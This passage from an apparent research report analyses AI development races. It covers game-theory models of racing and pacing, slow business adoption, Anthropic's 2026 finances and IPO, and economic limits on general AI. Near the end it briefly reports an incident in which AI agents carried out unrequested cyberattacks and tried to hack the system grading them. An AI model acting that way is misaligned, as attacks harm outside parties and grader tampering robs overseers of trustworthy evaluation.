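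In this model, the laboratories' payoffs don't include revenue from customers during the race. Slow absorption could still change the value of a lead, though this is an inference and the effect could go either way. If most customers have barely started to reorganize when a second developer arrives a year later, that developer has lost little. But if the first customers to reorganize build skills and processes that work with only one developer's models, an early lead could be hard to reverse.

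One laboratory achieves fairly little by slowing down alone. Gan calculates that if one of the three slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three slow to that pace.

### Racing and pacing as equilibria

Two rivals can sometimes restrain each other without an enforceable agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study when profit-seeking firms would do this. In their model, two firms each choose at every moment how fast to advance their capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which might represent the state of safety research or how prepared institutions are, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster that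 would permanently end both firms' profits arrives at a constant rate, called the hazard.

A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls, at a lower rate, with its rival's. A firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns e^(αA − βB), where α is larger than β. With α = 2 and β = 1, an advance of 0.1 raises a firm's profit by 22%, and the same advance by its rival lowers it by about 10%. If both firms advance by 0.1, both profits rise by about 11%.

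Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behavior. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, two firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance at its speed, g, and so run no risk. If one falls behind, it catches up at full speed, and the leader may slow down or pause to let it, depending on how far it is above the threshold. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by departing from it alone. Their main result divides the possibilities by the size of the hazard:

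| Hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | yes | no |
| Between the two cutoffs | yes | yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | no | yes |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms do better by racing, even allowing for the disaster. The upper cutoff is the growth a leading firm gives up by slowing to the threshold's speed while its rival keeps racing. Slowing down against a rival that never does is worthwhile only if the hazard is above this cutoff.

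The table below gives an example with g = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever the leader is above the threshold. Payoffs are total profits, discounted at a rate of 3 and divided by the firm's starting rate of profit. If time is in years, both the hazard and the discount rate are extremely high, so the numbers only illustrate how the model works.

| | α = 2, β = 1 | α = 1.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
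| Lower cutoff | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Upper cutoff | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Payoff if both pace | 0.400 | 0.385 |
| Payoff if both race | 0.345 | 0.323 |
| Payoff to a firm 0.1 ahead that paces until its rival catches up, after which both race | 0.340 | 0.327 |
| Equilibria | racing and pacing | pacing only |

In the first column, both firms would prefer that neither race, since pacing yields 0.400 instead of 0.345. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340, so if each firm expects the other to race, both will. In the second column, profits depend a fifth less on capability. The leader then gains a little by slowing down even if its rival races, so racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

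### Slow customers in this model

Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss slow absorption, but it seems likely to lower both α and β, because customers who can't make much use of a better model won't pay much more for it, whoever sells it. If it lowered each by a fifth, the firms would move from a situation where they might race to one where they would pace, as the table shows. Raising the speed of safety progress from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the cutoffs by exactly the same amount.

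The result depends on both rates falling together. Suppose customers are so attached to their current supplier that a rival's progress hardly affects it, but they still pay for that supplier's improvements. Then β falls to 0.1 while α stays at 2. A firm now loses almost nothing to its rival's progress and keeps nearly all the growth from racing, so the lower cutoff rises to 0.95. This is above the hazard of 0.9, so pacing is no longer an equilibrium.

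If customers could use the next generation of AI without reorganizing, α would rise, and β probably would too. If both doubled, to 4 and 2, the lower cutoff would be 1.0 and the firms would race. As in the single-seller example, slow absorption eases the pressure to race only if developers expect it to continue.

The model also leaves out much of what makes absorption slow. It assumes that profits respond to capability immediately, development is free and neither firm runs short of money. Lowering α therefore only roughly represents customers who take years to start paying. With a true lag, a firm that raced would face the danger at once but collect the extra profit later, which should make racing less attractive than it is in the model. Firms that needed early revenue to fund development might not be able to race at all.

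### Hidden models and slow customers

When racing and pacing are both equilibria, pacing can last because each firm expects its rival to start racing if the rival sees it pull ahead. That threat is weaker if a firm can advance in secret. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed deployment lag to their model, during which a firm's rival can't see what it has developed.

A longer deployment lag makes pacing harder to sustain when the hazard is between the two cutoffs. With α = 2 and β = 1, their formula allows pacing up to a lag of 0.61 units of time, or about seven months if the unit is a year. A firm that secretly raced for that long would be 0.30 ahead when its rival found out. If the firm kept racing, the rival could never catch up, because both have the same top speed. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, firms won't pace permanently at any lag. When it is above the upper cutoff, they can pace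 permanently at any lag, because even secret racing gains a firm nothing.

This result doesn't apply to the absorption lag. The deployment lag causes trouble because it hides a firm's progress, but once a developer releases a system, its rivals can test it the same day, even if hospitals and insurance offices take ten years to reorganize around it. The two lags also affect the danger differently. In this model, an internal system creates neither profit nor risk until the firm deploys it, whereas a released system could be dangerous long before most customers have learned to profit from it.

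The absorption lag could still have an indirect effect if it prompts a developer to release new versions less often, because the longer deployment lag would let a larger lead build up unseen. The developer could offset this by letting outside evaluators track its internal models, which Fudenberg and Koh say would make pacing easier to sustain.

### Slow detection and low trust

Some heads of AI companies say they would like to slow down if others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said, "I would prefer that", but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, begin with this exchange and ask why two firms that both want to stop might not stop.

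In this model, each firm advances until it decides to stop, after which it can't restart. The danger comes from developing more capable technology, not from using what exists, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they stop once the hazard is high enough compared with the profit from going further.

Slow detection changes this, because a firm that stops first stands still while its rival advances, and the danger continues until the rival notices and stops too. For a constant hazard λ and a discount rate r, racing forever is an equilibrium if firms detect a stop at a rate below rα/(λ − α + β). In one of the paper's examples, r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so ruling out that equilibrium requires a detection rate of at least 1/15, which means an average delay of at most 15 units of time. If slow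 absorption lowered α and β by a fifth, the maximum average delay would rise to 20. This is again an inference, since the model doesn't include slow customers.

Distrust can do more damage than slow detection. Suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a kind that never stops, whatever happens. With the same numbers and an average detection delay of 2, the model gives these results:

- If the chance that the rival would be willing to stop is below about 9%, every equilibrium has both firms racing until disaster.
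- Between about 9% and 17%, two willing firms might stop together at the start, but they might also race forever, because neither will stop first.
- Above about 17%, stopping first can be worth the risk. At 50%, the probability that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4%.

Faster detection doesn't always help. It makes a firm more willing to stop first, but it also means the firm loses less by racing until the rival has visibly stopped. If the chance of a willing rival is about 8%, the firms could stop together when detection takes 3 units of time on average. With a delay of 1 they always race, and they become willing to stop first only when the delay falls below about 0.6. These thresholds depend heavily on the chosen numbers and on the assumption that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh note that if existing systems remained dangerous, firms already facing a high risk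 would have less future profit to protect and might race for longer.

Slow absorption doesn't let developers see inside a rival's laboratory or assure them that the rival would stop. Two developers with disappointing sales might therefore both want a pause and still race.

Managers may also be less calculating about rivals than the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a game with at least five rounds. In each round, a player could advance safely by 1 step or unsafely by 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves gave a higher immediate payoff but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players were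 more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

The finding about opponents comes from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, and the volunteers were not AI executives. The experiment also varied the risk rather than the prize, so it doesn't directly test the effect of slow sales. But if executives behave like the volunteers, they might respond to a rival's new model largely regardless of how much customers would pay for it.

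## What does slow revenue do to the companies at the frontier?

Businesses may be slow to absorb AI, but by late 2026 their spending on it was rising fast. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter, 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Meanwhile, the share of working hours in which Americans used generative AI rose only slightly.

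Slow revenue is dangerous for Anthropic because it has signed contracts to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, without knowing how much its customers will buy. If revenue arrived late, Anthropic could put more effort into helping customers use its models, or try to persuade investors to wait for something much bigger. If neither worked, it could run short of money and have to slow down.

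### Revenue, spending and commitments

| Anthropic in 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

The first-quarter figures are Rijo's half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion charge for a donation-matching program. Without that non-cash charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. In 2025, Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion, as Almazora (2026) reported in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*.

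Anthropic also reported a net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, explains that most of it came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, so the loss is a poor measure of how the business performed. Operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months.

Most of Anthropic's computing goes into future models. In the first half of the year it spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026). A company with these accounts would become extremely profitable if it could stop developing new models, keep its customers and cancel the computing it no longer needed.

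Tully counts $630 billion of spending contracts in the October filing, and Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value. Its customers have promised much less in return. In June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

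OpenAI has released much less about its finances. Its annualized revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer's figures in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* (Estrada, 2026). Its computing capacity grew from 0.2 to 0.6 to about 1.9 gigawatts over the same years, so revenue stayed close to $10 billion per gigawatt. Customers may have been using all of that capacity, or OpenAI may just have bought computers as fast as its revenue allowed. It expects to go public in 2027, according to *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026).

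Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX supply much of Anthropic's computing and share the risk. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud business alone. When Anthropic leases from a company like Microsoft, the supplier pays for the chips and other equipment, which make up about 80% of a data center's cost. The supplier would be left with that equipment if Anthropic couldn't pay. Some suppliers also let Anthropic end its contract early. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

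Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, and can fund them from their other large businesses. Slow AI revenue would probably hurt a developer that sells only AI much sooner than it would hurt Google.

### Ordering computers before the customers arrive

Data centers take years to plan, power and equip, so a developer has to order capacity long before it knows how much it will sell. Bigger orders take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing adds a year to the wait. A company can rent capacity at short notice instead, but Anthropic said its short-term computing cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts.

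In an early 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a developer that buys computing power to match its expected revenue can go bankrupt if that revenue arrives just a year late.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in revenue this year and expects $100 billion next year. Computing costs half of revenue when customers use all of it. The developer has to order next year's computing now. It could order $50 billion of computing, enough to serve the revenue it expects, or more cautiously order $10 billion, enough to serve only $20 billion of sales.

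| Computing ordered | Profit if revenue arrives on time | Profit if revenue stays at $10 billion for another year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 billion | −$40 billion |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $0 |

The large order has the higher expected profit if the chance of revenue arriving on time is better than even. At a 60% chance, its expected profit is $14 billion, against $6 billion for the small order. But a developer that placed the large order with $30 billion in cash and no way to borrow more would also have a 40% chance of going bankrupt. A developer that expected revenue merely to double would place the small order, and a year's delay would cost it only the profit it had hoped for. A year's delay is so dangerous for AI companies because they are planning for much faster growth.

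Anthropic seems to have ordered too little for 2026, since it had to rent so much at short notice. Its later commitments carry more risk of being too large, and that risk depends on when the payments fall due. Rijo describes them as extending over two decades. Spread evenly over that period, $895 billion would be about $45 billion a year, less than the $68 billion a year that Anthropic was earning at its third-quarter rate. If it all fell due within five years, the bill would be $179 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would then be short by $111 billion a year before paying any other costs, and the $122 billion in cash and short-term investments that Tully reports would last about 13 months.

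### What happens to the spare computers

In the example, a developer that placed the large order and then waited a year for revenue would have customers for only a tenth of its computing. It could use the rest to train its next model at little extra cost, so the delay in demand could make research faster for as long as the money lasted.

The computers could also go to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides a committed stock of computing among customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. In one case, moving some computing from customers to safety research lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, but customers lose services they wanted. Using computing that customers had not taken up would avoid that loss, though the paper does not examine this case. A company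 losing $40 billion a year would still be strongly tempted to use that computing on whatever might bring in revenue soonest.

### Helping customers use what exists

OpenAI said at the start of 2026 that it wanted to close the capability overhang, and it expanded its program for governments. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote after the World Economic Forum in January that companies had a "change-management challenge, not a belief gap", as Estrada reports. Friar's view is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organizations determine how fast AI is adopted.

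Anthropic has tried to make its revenue more predictable by offering businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, according to Herrera and Kahn. A customer that must pay for a set amount of AI has a reason to learn to use it, although MedTech's employees, with their 200-query quotas, showed that people can also use up an allowance on queries of little value. Some businesses have instead cut back on AI because of the cost, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*.

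None of this appears to have replaced work on the next model. Anthropic spent four times as much on computing for research and development as on computing for customers, and OpenAI kept releasing more capable models all year. Neither company's published figures show how much it spends on helping customers reorganize. That spending could be large, but it would have to be several billion dollars a quarter to rival spending on research.

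### Promising a much larger market

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic has described its total addressable market, what it could earn if it won every possible customer, as $30 trillion. That is roughly what the whole American economy produces in a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic was earning about 0.2% of that market. Businesses spend far less than $30 trillion on software, so the figure only makes sense if AI can do a large part of the work that employers now pay people to do. This is an inference, but it's hard to see where else so much money could come from.

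Anthropic also told investors that it needs to use AI to improve AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, is the core of the business plan, and that the company says it will otherwise lose to its rivals. In the November amendment, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

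Anthropic may have exaggerated in its prospectus how much depends on the next model. It has a reason to describe a huge market because it wants to sell shares, and to avoid lawsuits it lists almost anything that could go wrong, including falling behind its rivals. But its spending on research is real and fits what it told investors.

Investors don't have to believe in general AI to buy the shares. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If revenue grew fivefold and the company kept a quarter of it as profit, it would earn about $85 billion a year. The price would then be 18 times its profit, which is ordinary for a large company. A fivefold increase would take a lot of coding and office work, but nothing close to $30 trillion. So we can't tell from the share price whether investors are paying for general AI or for a very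 successful software business.

### Running short of money

Expert-system companies and the builders of fiber-optic networks had to stop when their funding ran out. Anthropic had no such trouble raising money in 2026. It priced its IPO at $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78 (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), surpassing the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Investors bid Anthropic's shares up 17% on the first day of trading, even as American stock indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

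Shareholders who lost patience would have trouble forcing a change of plan. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives its founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake in the company that generally appoints a majority of the directors. The company also has a legal duty to balance shareholders' profits against the responsible development of AI. The founders could therefore slow down or keep racing against investors' wishes while the company had cash, but investors could refuse to provide more.

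In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the companies in the race seemed to be slowing down, though they had no formal agreement to do so. Siegler pointed to a White House plan to vet new models and to the industry's talk of pacing. A lack of money is unlikely to explain any slowdown, since Anthropic had raised $65 billion three months earlier.

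### Would pacing be good for business?

In September Amodei published an essay calling on developers to slow the improvement of their models. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to bring in authoritarian governments as well (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). Several writers soon pointed out that the leading companies might profit from such a slowdown.

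Ben Thompson, who writes about technology and business strategy, makes the fullest version of the argument in *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026). He accepts that the call for pacing comes from a real concern about safety, but argues that pacing would also solve commercial problems for the leading laboratories. In his account, models have improved so quickly that several gaps, or "overhangs", have opened around them, including a capability overhang. Slower improvement would give the companies time to close these gaps.

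Another worry is who will earn the profits. An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. In the spring, Thompson had argued that Anthropic and OpenAI would be very profitable because they built the two together, and customers couldn't easily replace one part. By September Thompson was less sure, having built a harness with AI's help and found it difficult but possible. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had also told Thompson that Microsoft would run models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, including free ones, in a single harness. If customers can swap models easily, model makers have less power to charge for them.

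The title of Reed Albergotti's Semafor article, *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026), indicates a blunter conclusion. He suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but objected that the proposals would all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public."

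Anthropic's accounts show how large the benefit could be. It had an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026. If every developer had agreed to halve its research computing, and Anthropic could have cancelled what it didn't need, it would have saved $4.9 billion and made about four times as much profit. But as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a company that wants such an agreement may still lose by slowing down first. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is willing to bring in outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but not to slow down unless they do too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem across the industry.

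### Cheaper models and customers who leave

The leading companies may not be able to keep selling their present models at a good price, though the commercial case for pacing assumes they could. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

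If a developer stopped improving its model and competition pushed the price down as fast as the cost, after a year customers would have to use the model 13 times as much for the developer to earn the same revenue. If they only doubled their use, its revenue would fall by 85%. If no rival could match the model, falling costs would instead raise the developer's profits, so the effect depends heavily on how close the competition is.

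Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by only about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Pultz cites in *Where AI Compute Goes When the Models Stop Getting Better*. If open-weight developers continued at full speed, they would catch up in about four months if the leaders stopped, or eight if the leaders went at half speed. After that, customers could get equally good models elsewhere for less, and the leaders' only advantage would be better service and software.

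Supporters of pacing reply that the followers would slow down too. Some of them train their models on the output of better ones, a method called distillation. *America First* argues that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gained something from American models through distillation, though its developers are also very capable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues more generally that Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal if American models improved more slowly. Nobody knows how much of the followers' progress depends on copying. If half of it did, and that half slowed down along with the leaders, the followers would still catch up with a leader that had stopped, but it would take them twice as long, or eight months.

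The leading companies disagree about open-weight models. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting them, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for tighter controls on distillation and on the chips that help Chinese companies build powerful open models. Anthropic would gain commercially from such controls. But OpenAI's signature on Huang's letter is hard to explain if the leading companies mainly wanted to protect their prices.

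Customers also leave when a better closed model comes along. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers who disliked its recent Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, and partly to Anthropic's data-retention rules and possibly the season. A shortage of computing power could also have held back sales. Still, Anthropic's managers could reasonably conclude that a few months with the second-best model had cost them billions of dollars.

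### What the companies did in 2026

The events of 2026 best fit the idea that the promise of a larger prize drives these companies. Anthropic put most of its computing power into future models, told investors that it had to automate AI research to keep up, and raised more money in a share offering than any company had before. Anthropic and OpenAI both worked on helping customers while continuing to race, and neither ran out of money.

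The year was a poor test of slow revenue, though, because Anthropic's revenue grew so fast. It shows that a developer will keep racing while its customers are paying, even if they haven't absorbed much, but not what it would do if they stopped paying. With $895 billion in commitments, it might then have to respond suddenly. It might cut research to save cash, or put everything it has into a model that could do customers' work without their help.

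Outsiders can't see which of these Anthropic's managers would choose, or whether Amodei would call for pacing if it were bad for business. They also know very little about OpenAI's commitments and cash. OpenAI's prospectus, when it comes, should show how much the company has promised to spend and how much of that it could cancel.

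## Would general AI have to wait for the rest of the economy?

A $30 trillion market for AI makes sense only if AI can do much of the work that employers now pay people to do. A developer will earn that money soon only if customers adopt such AI faster than they have adopted present models. General AI would probably spare customers some of the reorganizing, though law, distrust and physical work would still cause delays. AI companies, however, can use a new model in their own research before releasing it, so they don't have to wait for hospitals or insurers to change.

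### A new employee instead of a new tool

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the best-known argument that general AI would escape the absorption lag. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire five minutes after arriving, who has read none of the company's documents and met none of the staff. The model could also work on a task for only the equivalent of a few minutes, and it couldn't use a computer as an office worker does. Aschenbrenner expected developers to fix these problems by about 2027, producing a "drop-in remote worker" that could join a company's video calls, learn its software and work independently for weeks to complete a project.

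Companies already know how to manage people who work remotely, so a drop-in worker would need much less co-invention than present AI. Earlier models take a lot of tedious work to fit into a business, and Aschenbrenner thought that work could well take longer than building the drop-in worker. Many companies would then still be reorganizing around one kind of AI when another arrived that made the reorganization unnecessary.

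Suppose an insurer could use present AI to cut its office costs by 20% over five years, or 4 percentage points a year. If a drop-in AI worker arrived after two years and halved the original costs within another year, the insurer's savings would jump from 8% to 50%. Aschenbrenner calls this kind of jump a "sonic boom". If customers would adopt the next system without the usual lag, their slowness with present AI makes a seller more eager to build it.

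Progress toward such a worker has been roughly on Aschenbrenner's schedule. Sarma and colleagues report a December 2025 estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of tasks, mostly in software, that take a person nearly five hours. The length of task that AI can complete half the time had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would reach a 40-hour week around September 2027, or sooner if the recent faster pace continues. But AI would still fail at about half of those week-long tasks, and few employers would keep a worker with that failure rate.

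Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares general AI to a highly skilled immigrant. Nobody has to redesign the economy before such a person arrives. Within weeks or months, the newcomer looks for work, learns what an employer needs and perhaps starts a business. In the discussion of *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes also responds to doubts about who would buy the extra output. When a population grows through births or immigration, demand rises along with production, and many products become cheaper as companies get better at making them. Byrnes expects the same if the newcomers are AI systems. One reader objected that people want things for their own sake and an AI might not. Byrnes replied that some people mainly want to go to Mars or cure cancer, and spend their money on that.

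If AI systems could start companies, established firms might not need to reorganize. A new insurer with AI staff would have no old departments to rearrange, much as a factory built in the 1920s had no drive shafts to remove. It could take customers from older insurers while those firms were still deciding what to do.

### What a new employee can't speed up

Real immigrants often have a harder time than this comparison suggests. A doctor who moves to another country may spend years requalifying. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, says the obstacles to full automation include rules that protect licensed professionals, the difficulty of building robots, and people's preference for a human in some roles. Sarma and colleagues add liability and political opposition. Before companies let an AI design bridges, for example, they may want to know who would pay if one collapsed.

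Employers also have to trust general AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that graded them. An employer who has read about this will probably limit what an AI worker can access and pay people to check its work. The checking takes time and removes some of the advantage of hiring AI.

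General AI, as defined here, does cognitive work, so much physical work would remain. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* notes that general-purpose robotics has lagged behind progress in language and vision, so AI may take over a large share of office work before physical jobs. A drop-in worker might design a warehouse in an afternoon, but the builders would still need a site and a permit, and construction would take several months.

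Not all of these obstacles reduce a developer's revenue. Tawil points out that top lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour, which gives their firms a strong reason to use AI wherever the rules allow. A firm could keep its senior lawyers to sign documents and talk to clients, and hire fewer juniors each year. The developer would then get part of what the juniors used to earn, even though the law still required a human lawyer.

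### The weak-link argument

Many economists have a more general reason to expect a delay. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. More of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another, so the scarcest tasks, or "weak links", limit total output. For example, a restaurant can't serve more meals than its cooks can make, however fast its computer takes orders.

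Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published a related paper by Jones, uses software as an example. Americans spend about 2% of national output on it. If software became free and unlimited, they would be somewhat better off, but they would have little more food, housing or medical care than before.

The size of the gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. In this kind of model σ is below 1. If tasks that account for a share s of spending become unlimited, and the output of all other tasks stays the same, total output is multiplied by

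(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of spending on tasks that become unlimited | Gain in output if σ = 0.5 | Gain in output if σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 19% |
| 90% | 900% | 78% |
| 99% | 9,900% | 216% |

The 19% matches an illustrative figure from Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, for AI that replaces all cognitive labor, assuming that labor makes up half of the economy's inputs. With σ at 0.5, the same AI would double output. The table also leaves out anything displaced workers would produce in other jobs, so it understates the gains. Either way, the largest gains come at the end. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after the "vast majority" of the weak links have gone.

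Jones and Tonetti ran two simulations of the American economy. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Even if AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes take more than 30 years to become infinite, which happens around 2060. Infinite incomes are impossible, but the result means that growth in the model keeps accelerating without limit once machines can do every task.

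These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks Americans had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic", and they warn that their numbers may change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that automation will come much sooner than they assume. Their fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% a year by 2040, whereas Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

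*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. The economy then eventually automates every task that would otherwise hold back growth, and output grows as fast as computing power does. But this assumption includes physical work, which goes beyond general AI as this report defines it. An economy with AI that excels at office work but few robots would still be somewhere in the middle of the table.

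A small gain for the economy could still be a large prize for a developer. A 19% increase in American output would be worth nearly $6 trillion a year, more than 80 times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. If only one developer could supply the AI, it might keep a large part of that. If several could, competition would push prices down and customers would get most of the benefit. Weak links make this worse for sellers, because when one task becomes abundant and the others don't, people spend a smaller share of their income on it. If this argument is right, a developer has less reason to expect vast revenue from a crowded market, but would still benefit from being the only supplier.

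Developers also have a reason to pursue general AI instead of improving existing uses. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if Americans had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the old ones, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. If AI follows the same pattern, a model that can take on new tasks will add more to productivity than one that gets better at writing sales pitches.

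### What agents in firms show so far

Sarma and colleagues call the speed at which general AI would change the economy the "diffusion crux", one of three questions on which they think forecasts mainly depend. They doubt that gradually accumulating evidence will settle the question. The small gains so far could mean that AI really does spread slowly, or that companies are in the early, costly part of the productivity J-curve. People who expect rapid diffusion can also argue that general AI would solve its own adoption problems, so the slow adoption of weaker systems is a poor guide to how fast it would spread.

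AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, should be somewhat better evidence than chatbots because they are closer to a drop-in worker. They do well on assignments that someone else has defined. The tasks in OpenAI's GDPval test come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. Tawil reports that expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as good as a human's or better in 83% of comparisons. Newer models still fell short of employees when Epoch AI tested them on Epoch AI's own work. The two tests had different graders and standards, but producing a good document on request is also only part of an employee's job.

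Employers may already be substituting agents for inexperienced staff. Tawil describes a Stanford study which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to other workers since the release of ChatGPT, while employment among older workers had not changed. Other researchers dispute how much of the decline was caused by AI. If AI is responsible, it is replacing new hires before it can replace the experienced workers who would have trained them.

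Even an employer enthusiastic about AI runs into limits. At Anthropic, non-technical staff couldn't read everything their agents wrote. For well-defined work such as coding, current agents seem to require less reorganization than a chatbot does, but a company still has to decide who assigns their work and who checks it.

### AI research needs no outside customer

Aschenbrenner accepts that society might slow the use of AI in medicine and law, but thinks this would hardly matter because "we don't need to automate everything—just AI research." Researchers at an AI company do nearly all their work on computers. They read papers, think of an idea, write code to test it and study the results. They need no robots or patients, and they know this job better than any other, so they can easily tell what a model is getting wrong.

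If a model can do some of this work, recursive self-improvement follows. The model helps its developer find improvements sooner, the developer uses them to train a better model, and the better model helps even more with the next round. Aschenbrenner estimated that by 2027 a leading developer could run enough copies to match 100 million human researchers. That might speed up progress only tenfold, because experiments would still need computing power and good ideas would get harder to find. Better methods had been making AI about three times as efficient every year, so ten years of progress in one year would make it about 100,000 times as efficient.

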